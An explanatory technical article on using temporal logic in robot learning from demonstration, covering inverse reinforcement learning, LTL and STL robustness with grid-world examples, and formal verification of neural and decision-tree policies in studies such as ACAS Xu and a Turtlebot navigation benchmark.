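# Temporal logic in robot learning from demonstration: verifying learned policies or inferring rewards

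## Demonstrations, rewards and temporal logic

In learning from demonstration, a robot learns a skill from examples of somebody performing it instead of from a hand-written program. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must happen over time, for instance that a robot must eventually return to its charger or must never enter a certain room. It comes from computer science, where engineers use it to check programs. Any complete run of a robot either satisfies a temporal logic formula or violates it, and roboticists who teach by demonstration use this property in two ways. Some train the robot first and then check the result against the formula. Others use the formula and the demonstrations to construct the reward on which the robot will train.

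### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

The usual model of a robot and its surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule, today often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

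Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot tries different actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that led to high totals. The designer has to express everything they want in the reward, which is hard. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) gives the example of driving, where the designer must decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

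With a demonstration, the designer doesn't have to make that decision. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with actions, of someone performing the task. Puranic (2024), in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, lists three ways to collect one: a person can move the robot's arm by hand, steer the robot by remote control, or perform the task in front of a camera. Puranic also divides learning methods into those that copy the demonstrator's actions and those that copy the demonstrator's intent.

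Behaviour cloning treats every recorded pair of observation and action as a training example and fits the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, without using a reward. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), its weakness is that the training data cover the states in the demonstrations but not those that the policy's own mistakes produce. A slightly misaligned grasp leads to a camera image unlike anything in the recordings, the next action is then a guess, and the errors compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system itself is stable. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoid the problem, so it is at least partly due to what people choose to record. Even so, *Physical AI* notes that human demonstrations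 have solved tasks on which the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a demonstrator's intent in the form of a reward function. It starts from an MDP with no reward, assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Training a policy on the inferred reward is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the two steps together are called apprenticeship learning. Inferring a reward is useful because a driver's preferences about speed, distance and lane should carry over to a new road, where steering angles recorded on another road are of little use.

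### What demonstrations leave open

When people demonstrate a task, they show the robot successes. Someone who steers a robot to a shelf without hitting anything has not shown it a collision or marked one as bad. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, object to the common assumption that demonstrations are enough to learn the task. They argue that it often fails when the task has safety requirements that the demonstrations did not contain. Puranic similarly notes that each demonstration starts from one configuration and meets one pattern of disturbances, so a policy learned from it may act unsafely under others.

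One might hope that IRL would fill the holes, since a reward function has a value everywhere, including in states nobody visited. But the demonstrations do not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that set out the problem, characterised every reward for which a given policy π is optimal. For finitely many states, with R as the list of their rewards, the condition is that

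(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy and P_a those under action a. The inequality means that taking a different action once and then returning to the policy never increases the expected total. If R = 0, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy, so a reward that is zero everywhere is consistent with every possible behaviour, including the demonstrator's.

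One could ban that trivial solution, but others would remain. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the sources of ambiguity. Constant rewards such as zero always fit. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states give the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard both of these as matters of notation. The important ambiguity arises when two rewards with different incentives make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment where the learner has observed it. They prove that a learner who can choose the environments can remove this ambiguity with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. A roboticist with forty recordings from one kitchen can't choose the environments.

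The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes IRL algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward from the set that fits the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the demonstrated policy most sharply from other policies and, as The Gradient explains, added a penalty on large rewards so that most states have zero reward. These preferences are reasonable, but they are not evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

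For some purposes, this matters very little. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on the known result that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition for an arbitrary function Φ of the state, preserves the set of optimal policies. Anyone who only wants a policy can ignore such differences. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that for this purpose it is enough to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert, although it may never recover the expert's reward. But their guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If nobody listed "distance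 from the stove" as a feature, no choice of weights will penalise closeness to the stove. A requirement missing from both the demonstrations and the features has to be supplied separately, for example as a temporal logic formula.

### Linear and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen" that are true or false at each moment. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, so a run of the robot becomes a sequence of these sets. Formulas combine propositions using the Boolean operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before then. The two most useful operators are defined using "until". F φ, "eventually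 φ", is shorthand for true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", is shorthand for ¬F ¬φ.

Nesting temporal operators lets a formula express more. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list GF φ for a place the robot must keep revisiting and G(φ ⇒ F ψ) for a request that must always get a response. The order of the symbols matters. Their formula for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor contains ¬G epoxy, which the robot satisfies by being off the epoxy once. Keeping it off the epoxy at all times requires G ¬epoxy.

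Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false propositions of LTL with thresholds on real-valued signals, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least half a metre", and puts a time interval on each temporal operator. For example, F with the subscript [0,9] means "at some time between now and nine time units from now". Tumova and colleagues point out that, as a result, verification questions that are generally decidable for LTL are generally undecidable for STL.

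In return STL offers a number as well as a verdict. The robustness ρ of a signal is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Meaning at time t | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the signal x meets a threshold | μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ) |
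| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G_I φ | φ holds throughout the interval I from now | the minimum of ρ(φ) over that interval |
| F_I φ | φ holds at some time in I from now | the maximum of ρ(φ) over that interval |
| φ U_I ψ | ψ holds at some time in I, and φ until then | the maximum, over times in I, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that time and the lowest ρ(φ) up to it |

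"And" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, because a single failure makes them false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, since they need only one success to be true.

### A grid of six by six

Puranic illustrates all this with a robot on a grid of 36 cells. It starts at (0,1), moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and must end at (4,5). Some cells are red and out of bounds. There are two requirements:

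φ₁ = F_[0,9] (dist(x, goal) < 1), "reach the goal within nine steps";

φ₂ = G_[0,9] (dist_red(x) ≥ 1), "stay at least one cell away from the nearest red cell", which amounts to never entering one.

Distance is measured in moves, so a diagonal route is no shorter. Puranic's figure shows a green path that crosses red cells and a yellow path that avoids them. The coordinates here are illustrative. The red cells are (1,0), (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3). The yellow path goes straight up the left edge to (0,5) and then right along the top. The green path goes through (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Each path takes eight moves, the fewest possible, and the robot then rests at the goal for the ninth step.

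On the yellow path, the distance to the goal falls from 8 to 0, one cell at a time. The condition dist < 1 in φ₁ corresponds to the function 1 − dist, which rises from −7 to 1 along the path. "Eventually" takes the maximum of these values, so ρ(φ₁) = 1. The green path also reaches the goal, so it has the same ρ(φ₁).

For φ₂ the relevant function is dist_red − 1, and "always" takes its minimum along the path. On the yellow path the distances to the nearest red cell are 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 2, 3. The smallest is 2, so ρ(φ₂) = 1. On the green path they are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. The smallest is 0, so ρ(φ₂) = −1. A blue path that passes close to the red block, through (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4), is a useful comparison.

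| Path | Closest to goal | Closest to red | ρ(φ₁) | ρ(φ₂) | ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The green path enters two red cells but scores −1, the same as if it had entered one, because the score is a minimum and depends only on the worst moment. A score of exactly zero doesn't determine whether a requirement is met. The blue path scores 0 on φ₂ and satisfies it, while a robot that stopped right next to the goal would score 1 − 1 = 0 on φ₁ and violate it, because that threshold is strict. Both requirements here are measured in cells, but in driving the units would differ. Puranic warns that a speed margin of up to 60 miles per hour would outweigh a steering margin of up to 1.6 degrees in any weighted sum, so the scores need rescaling first.

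The grid also illustrates the ambiguity of rewards. A demonstration of the yellow path is consistent with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, since with discounting any eight-move route is optimal. It is equally consistent with a reward of 1 at the goal and −10 in every red cell. The green path is as good as the yellow one under the first reward but much worse under the second. More demonstrations of the yellow path would not distinguish the two rewards. Doing so by demonstration, in the manner of Amin and Singh, would require placing red cells so that they block every eight-move route, then observing whether the demonstrator takes a detour. The formula φ₂ avoids this ambiguity by specifying explicitly how to treat red cells.

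### "A, then B" needs memory

The next task has no deadline, but the robot must visit the corner A = (0,0) before going to B = (4,5). Because (1,0) is red, the only safe way in and out of the corner is through the starting cell (0,1). The shortest correct route goes down into the corner, back up to (0,1) and then along the yellow path, for a total of ten moves.

The robot must therefore go down the first time it reaches (0,1) but not the second. A policy that depends only on the current cell cannot do this. If its action at (0,1) is "down", the robot moves in and out of the corner forever, and if it is any other action, the robot never visits the corner. Choosing randomly at (0,1) would sometimes send the robot to B too early.

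The reward has the same problem. The last eight moves of the correct route are the yellow path, and an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action, must give those moves the same total whether or not the robot has been to the corner first. Putting a reward of 1 at A and 1 at B does not fix this, because the robot also receives both if it visits them in the wrong order, and it could stay near A and collect that reward repeatedly. The task needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on the history.

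An automaton can track the missing history. The LTL formula for the task is (¬B U A) ∧ F B, which means that B must stay false until A is true, and B must eventually be true. An algorithm can translate this formula into an automaton with four states, which could be labelled "waiting for A", "waiting for B", "done" and "failed". At each step, the automaton reads the propositions that are true in the robot's cell and updates its state. From "waiting for A", it moves to "waiting for B" if A is true, or to "failed" if B is true, and it stays in "failed" from then on.

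The product MDP combines the two. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a grid cell and an automaton state, 36 × 4 = 144 in all. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is T(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on the label L(s), and zero otherwise. The cell (0,1) is now split into several states, so the correct action can be down in ((0,1), waiting for A) and up in ((0,1), waiting for B). A reward of 1 for entering "done" depends only on the current pair and the next, so the Markov property holds again and standard reinforcement learning applies unchanged. The deadline in φ₁ similarly requires adding a counter to the state, because a cell does not show how many of the nine steps are left.

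Some tasks never finish, so they can't be judged by whether they are done. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The automaton for this task cycles through three states, and a run satisfies the formula if it passes through a designated accepting state infinitely often. This is a Büchi automaton, and every LTL formula has one. According to Tumova and colleagues, its size is in general exponential in the length of the formula, though usually much smaller in practice. In an MDP, where outcomes are random, the automaton generally has to be deterministic, and for some formulas that requires a different type of automaton whose size is doubly exponential.

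### One formula, two uses

Verification checks whether a finished policy satisfies a formula, given a model of the world and a set of starting conditions. Model checking is the classical example. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as exploring every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirming that all of them satisfy the formula or producing a counterexample, a concrete run that violates it. On the grid, a positive result would mean that, from (0,1), this policy reaches (4,5) within nine steps and never enters a red cell. This claim is about the policy, involves no reward, and does not depend on whether the policy came from cloning, IRL or a programmer.

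Reward inference with a temporal logic formula takes demonstrations and returns a reward function. Puranic's method, for example, scores each demonstration by its robustness and builds the reward from the scores. The result supports a claim about the reward, that maximising it should lead to a policy that satisfies the formula. Strictly, a reward is specification-consistent if all of its optimal policies satisfy the formula. At this stage, there may be no trained policy to make claims about.

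Either claim can be true while the other is false. A robot trained on the goal-only reward may happen to settle on the yellow path. A verifier would rightly pass that policy, yet the reward is not specification-consistent, because the green path through the red cells is also optimal under it. Conversely, the reward with the penalty is sound, but a robot can still drive through red if its training on that reward stops too early. Puranic's dissertation defines the reward-inference problem as finding a reward such that the policy trained on it satisfies every requirement. In a footnote to that definition, Puranic acknowledges that the ideal procedure would involve verification, whereas the dissertation only checks the trained policies empirically.

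## Proving that a trained policy satisfies a formula

A trained policy can complete a thousand runs without violating a formula and still violate it on the next. Verification aims to cover every possible run, but its result holds only for a specific policy, set of initial states, environment model and formula. For example, a proof that assumes the robot starts in the hallway on a dry floor does not cover a start in the kitchen or a wet floor.

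*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines a violation as a trajectory that starts in the initial set, is possible under both the policy and the model, and does not satisfy the formula. Engineers can replay such a counterexample or use it for retraining. Often the verifier can neither find a violation nor prove that none exists, because it runs out of time or memory or its approximations are too coarse, and it returns "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a violation exists, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Many tools phrase the query as a search for a violation, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means the policy failed and "UNSAT" means it passed.

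On the six-by-six grid, with one starting cell and no randomness, a policy has only one run, so verifying it only requires checking that run. Real robots have continuous states, so even a small initial set contains infinitely many starting states.

### One decision at a time

A simpler problem leaves out the environment. What Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification checks whether a network f maps any observation in a set X to an output in a forbidden set Y. For example, X might contain every lidar reading with an obstacle straight ahead, plus a margin for sensor noise, and Y every output in which "forward" gets the highest score. In temporal logic, this check covers formulas of the form G(observation ⇒ action), with no operator that links one moment to another.

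The most basic technique is interval propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Take a robot in a corridor whose position x runs from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall. A network with two hidden neurons computes how hard it steers back to the middle:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is the most common non-linear step in the networks that people verify. Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. For x in [0, 1], 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The same steps show that h₂ lies in [0, 1], and adding the two ranges gives [0, 2] for y. That range includes both allowed and forbidden values, so the answer is "unknown".

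In fact, y equals |2x − 1|, which never exceeds 1. It could reach 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, which would put the robot at both walls at once. Interval propagation misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. Splitting the input range solves the problem. For x in [0, 0.5], 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ = 0 and both h₂ and y lie in [0, 1]. The half from 0.5 to 1 gives the same result with the neurons swapped. Therefore y stays below 1.5 over the whole range, which completes the proof.

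Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. One split was enough here because it settled whether each neuron's input was above or below zero. A network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of input signs, which is over four billion for 32 neurons. Better bounds avoid most of the splits in practice, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of "or" clauses. Each 3-SAT puzzle is encoded as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Some input produces the forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

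### Good decisions, bad trajectory

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. Once a second it either keeps its speed or brakes, which slows it by 1 m/s, and then it moves for a second. Its policy is to brake whenever the wall is within 2 metres. The policy satisfies the single-decision requirement "within 2 metres of the wall, always brake" at every distance and speed the requirement covers.

If the robot starts 5 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, it keeps its speed and is 2 metres away after one second. It then brakes to 2 m/s, moves 2 metres and hits the wall. The formula G(distance > 0) is false, although every decision that the check covered was the required one. If the robot had braked from the start, its speed would have fallen to 2, 1 and 0 m/s while its distance went to 3, 2 and 2 metres. The single-decision check leaves out the dynamics, which are needed to work out that the robot has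 to brake at 5 metres.

The same gap exists in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that researchers have studied for years. Its designers proposed compressing its large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard test for verifiers. One of the usual properties is that the network must command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. At the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 standard queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

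Each of the 186 queries concerns a single decision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks directed it back into that path.

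### Model checking on a discrete abstraction

Closed-loop verification has to cover the policy and the environment together. If the world is discrete, model checking does this for any LTL formula. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action from the product MDP, and the model checker searches the states that remain reachable for a counterexample. For the task "A, then B", a counterexample is a path to "failed" or a loop that never gets to "done". For a task that never ends, such as visiting two offices forever, it is a reachable loop that avoids the accepting state.

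Before a formula can be proved, a continuous world has to be abstracted by dividing it into cells. To be sound, the abstraction must include a transition from one cell to another whenever any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. A proof on the abstraction then also holds for the original system. A counterexample may not, because it can enter a cell at its left edge and leave from its right edge even if no real trajectory connects the two.

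The number of cells is the obstacle. Dividing each of nine dimensions into ten parts gives a billion cells, and that count is then multiplied by the number of automaton states. Bak and Tran cite an earlier discrete abstraction of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and both aircraft at one fixed speed. The abstraction needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

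One method makes the system easier to check by adding a rounding step in front of the networks. This step maps every position, heading and speed to a point on a grid, so the networks receive only finitely many inputs and can be checked by running them on each one, without reasoning about their weights. The search works backwards from the collision states, which it divides into 1,267,200 regions. It computes which states could have led to each region one second earlier, and repeats this step until no predecessors remain or it reaches a valid initial state. At the fixed speeds used in an earlier study, the search took 61 seconds.

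Over the full range of speeds, the search found the collisions described above. With the drone restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it proved that no collisions occur, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Bak and Tran point out that this proof applies to a drone with the rounding step installed and does not cover the original networks. The counterexamples do apply to the original networks, because they replayed each one without rounding. Random testing would have had little chance of finding some of them. When the aircraft were also changing relative altitude, there were on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters.

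### Propagating sets of states

Reachability analysis keeps the state continuous and follows a set of states at once. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the basic step. From a set of current states, the tool bounds the actions the network can take, applies the dynamics, and encloses all possible next states in a box. It then repeats the step from that box, up to a chosen horizon T.

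If every box misses the obstacles, then G_[0,T] safe holds. If some box lies entirely inside the goal region, then F_[0,T] goal also holds. The same boxes give a lower bound on the robustness of any STL formula with a bounded horizon. The bound is computed by moving negations onto the thresholds, taking the worst value of each threshold function over each box, and combining these values with the usual minimum and maximum. A positive bound proves that the policy satisfies the formula. This method can prove an "always" formula with no time limit only if a later box fits inside the initial set, because the argument then repeats indefinitely.

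Each box contains some states the robot cannot reach, and the next box is computed from those states too. Suppose x is the robot's position relative to the corridor's centre line, and the robot halves its distance to the centre at each step, so x′ = x + u with the action u = −x/2. A two-neuron network can compute this action as u = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x). From [−1, 1], the true set shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], then to [−0.25, 0.25]. Interval propagation, however, puts u in [−0.5, 0.5] and adds it to x without accounting for u's dependence on x, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The next box is [−2.25, 2.25]. After five steps the robot is within 0.04 of the centre, while the box extends to 7.6 on either side.

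Practical tools get tighter bounds by splitting the initial set and by bounding the action with linear functions of the state instead of two fixed numbers. Treating all T steps as a single large network and bounding it once is also tighter, but takes more computation. The error still grows over many time steps, which *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) lists as an open problem. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) starts at the obstacle instead and computes an outer bound on the states from which the policy would steer into it.

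### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Certificates avoid following trajectories altogether. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state so that three conditions hold:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state s′.

If B starts at or below zero on a trajectory, it can then never rise above zero, so the trajectory never becomes unsafe. For the corridor robot, with the walls at −1 and 1, B(x) = x² − 1 works. If x² ≤ 1, then B(x′) = x²/4 − 1 is negative. This short calculation proves that the robot stays between the walls forever, whereas the boxes crossed the walls on the first step.

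A Lyapunov function V proves progress towards a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In this example, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the robot converges to the centre. Barriers prove formulas of the form G safe, while Lyapunov functions prove FG near_goal, which means "eventually near the goal, and always from then on". Neither directly expresses an order such as "A, then B".

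Researchers have to find the function, and failing to find one proves nothing about the policy. For polynomial dynamics, they can search for it with an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming. Otherwise, they train a second neural network as the certificate and then verify that network. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts the verification burden rather than removing it. But it replaces an infinite trajectory with a single-step query over the whole state space, which ordinary network verifiers can handle. The 2026 competition included 12 such queries, on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools decided all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These networks had a few thousand parameters each, compared with 138 million in the competition's largest image classifier.

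### VIPER: replacing the network with a tree

When a neural network is hard to verify, one option is to deploy a decision tree instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a neural policy in the usual way and then trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree selects an action by checking the state against a series of thresholds, so a solver can translate it directly into linear inequalities.

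The neural policy is the demonstrator. VIPER uses an existing method, DAGGER, to counter the compounding errors of plain behaviour cloning. DAGGER runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree visited, adds those actions to the data and trains again. VIPER adds a weight on each state, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total the network itself would get. The weight is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward and small where the choice hardly matters, so the tree uses its nodes mainly for critical states. On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a tree from plain DAGGER.

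Bastani and colleagues verified three kinds of property. They had no model of the game for Pong, so they checked only single decisions, measuring how far the state could change before the action changed. Verifying the tree took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a comparable neural network, Reluplex, an early neural network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

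The closed-loop test used a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree had played it perfectly in 50 trial games. The formula required that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen return there within 40 steps. Each return restores the starting condition, so a proof would mean that the tree never loses. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Either adding a node at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle by one unit fixed the problem, and Z3 then proved the formula in under 5 seconds.

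The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A tree with three nodes was enough, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable, even though both had perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree to imitate a classical controller instead before they could find a Lyapunov function.

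All of these proofs are about the tree, not the original network. The counterexample in simplified Pong did not occur with the network, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network has others. So the robot has to run the tree itself, and the tree has to perform well enough. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that a tree that approximates the network badly also performs badly, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to get within about 4% of the network's reward, and they reported no proof for that tree.

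### 780 policies for one robot

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues verified the networks themselves. Their robot was a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled platform that had to reach a target without a map. Each policy received nine numbers: seven lidar distance readings, taken 30 degrees apart, and the angle and distance to the target. It had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The team trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs.

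Amir and colleagues checked six properties of each policy. Three concerned a single decision: whether "forward" could get the highest score when an obstacle was less than 18.5 centimetres away, straight ahead or slightly to one side, and the other directions were free. The other three concerned progress. The natural formula for progress is F target, but without a map they had no model in which to prove it. They instead checked whether the robot could fail in three specific ways, by alternating right and left turns forever or by circling on the spot in either direction.

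A full circle takes twelve turns of 30 degrees, so the query contains twelve copies of the network, with a total of 384 ReLU neurons. The lidar beams are also 30 degrees apart, so each turn shifts the readings by one place and adds only one new reading. This relation between successive readings substitutes for the missing environment model.

| Policies that violate the property, out of 260 | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
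|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circling right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 could drive into an obstacle they had room to avoid, and 778 violated at least one property. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. Tests on the physical robot confirmed that the policies that failed did misbehave. A success rate of 96% is compatible with these failures because a training arena may rarely produce the combination of readings that a verifier can select. A gradient attack, which adjusts an input step by step towards a bad output, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

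The low numbers for circling need to be interpreted with care because the verifier left nearly three in ten of the twelve-step queries undecided. Collision queries took seconds, but twelve-step queries ran for hours, and they accounted for all of the 9.6% of queries that hit the twelve-hour limit.

The counterexamples are valid, but the results do not prove that the two policies that passed never choose to drive into an obstacle. According to an appendix, a violation counted only if the bad action won by more than a set margin. For collisions, this margin was larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75% of the policy's ordinary decisions. A policy could therefore choose "forward" in front of an obstacle by a typical margin and still pass.

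The two surviving policies in the study differed considerably in usefulness, since one would move forward with an obstacle 42 centimetres ahead and the other only when the obstacle was at least 88 centimetres away. A robot that never moves satisfies every collision-avoidance formula, so safety properties need to be verified alongside a progress property. Policies also sometimes lost a property as training continued. Amir and colleagues saved five versions from each of 52 training runs per algorithm, and found 21 cases with DDQN in which a later version could circle although an earlier one could not, compared with 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. A proof holds only for the weights that were verified, so a policy has to be verified again after any further training.

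### What the tools can handle in 2026

Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether the guarantee is absolute or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision or many, and how strong it is. In their overview, nearly all the tools with absolute guarantees work on single decisions, and the one exception certifies neural Lyapunov functions. The only entry under temporal logic gives a probabilistic guarantee. They also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so closed-loop methods can't be ranked the way the competition ranks single-decision tools.

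Tools for verifying single decisions have become good. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main instances using linear bounds, splitting and graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the survey's comparison on reinforcement-learning policies, bound-propagation tools of this type scaled better than exact solvers. Some newer methods map the whole region of inputs on which a policy fails, rather than only giving a yes-or-no answer. An exact map for one aircraft-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 91% of the region in 13 seconds.

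Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a bare "UNSAT", which means that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

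Verifying policies with memory is largely unsolved. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, so verifying it requires working out which hidden states can occur. Existing approximations include states that cannot occur, which leads to false alarms. Transformers add operations that, unlike ReLU, are not piecewise linear. Size is a problem even for simple networks. Amir and colleagues used 16 neurons per layer, where earlier work on the same robot had used 64, partly to make verification faster.

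## Checking policies too large for a complete proof

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction such as "close the laptop lid" and outputs commands for the robot's motors. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) used SmolVLA, one of the smaller VLAs. Its backbone has about 256 million parameters, while the Turtlebot policies that Amir and colleagues verified had fewer than 500.

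Some verifiers accept much smaller networks with the same kind of architecture. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team that proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Each query concerned one small image in which every colour value could change by at most 1/255. Some networks in the competition are far larger, but their inputs vary little. One group of image generators has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each restricted to a small range.

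Diffusion policies add a further difficulty. They turn random noise step by step into a chunk of consecutive actions, as *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes. In the design that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses, each step is another pass through the same network, and the robot then carries out the first few actions of the chunk without taking a new observation. A verifier would need one copy of the network per pass, with the noise as an extra input. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a proof would have to either cover extreme values that practically never occur or leave them out and become probabilistic.

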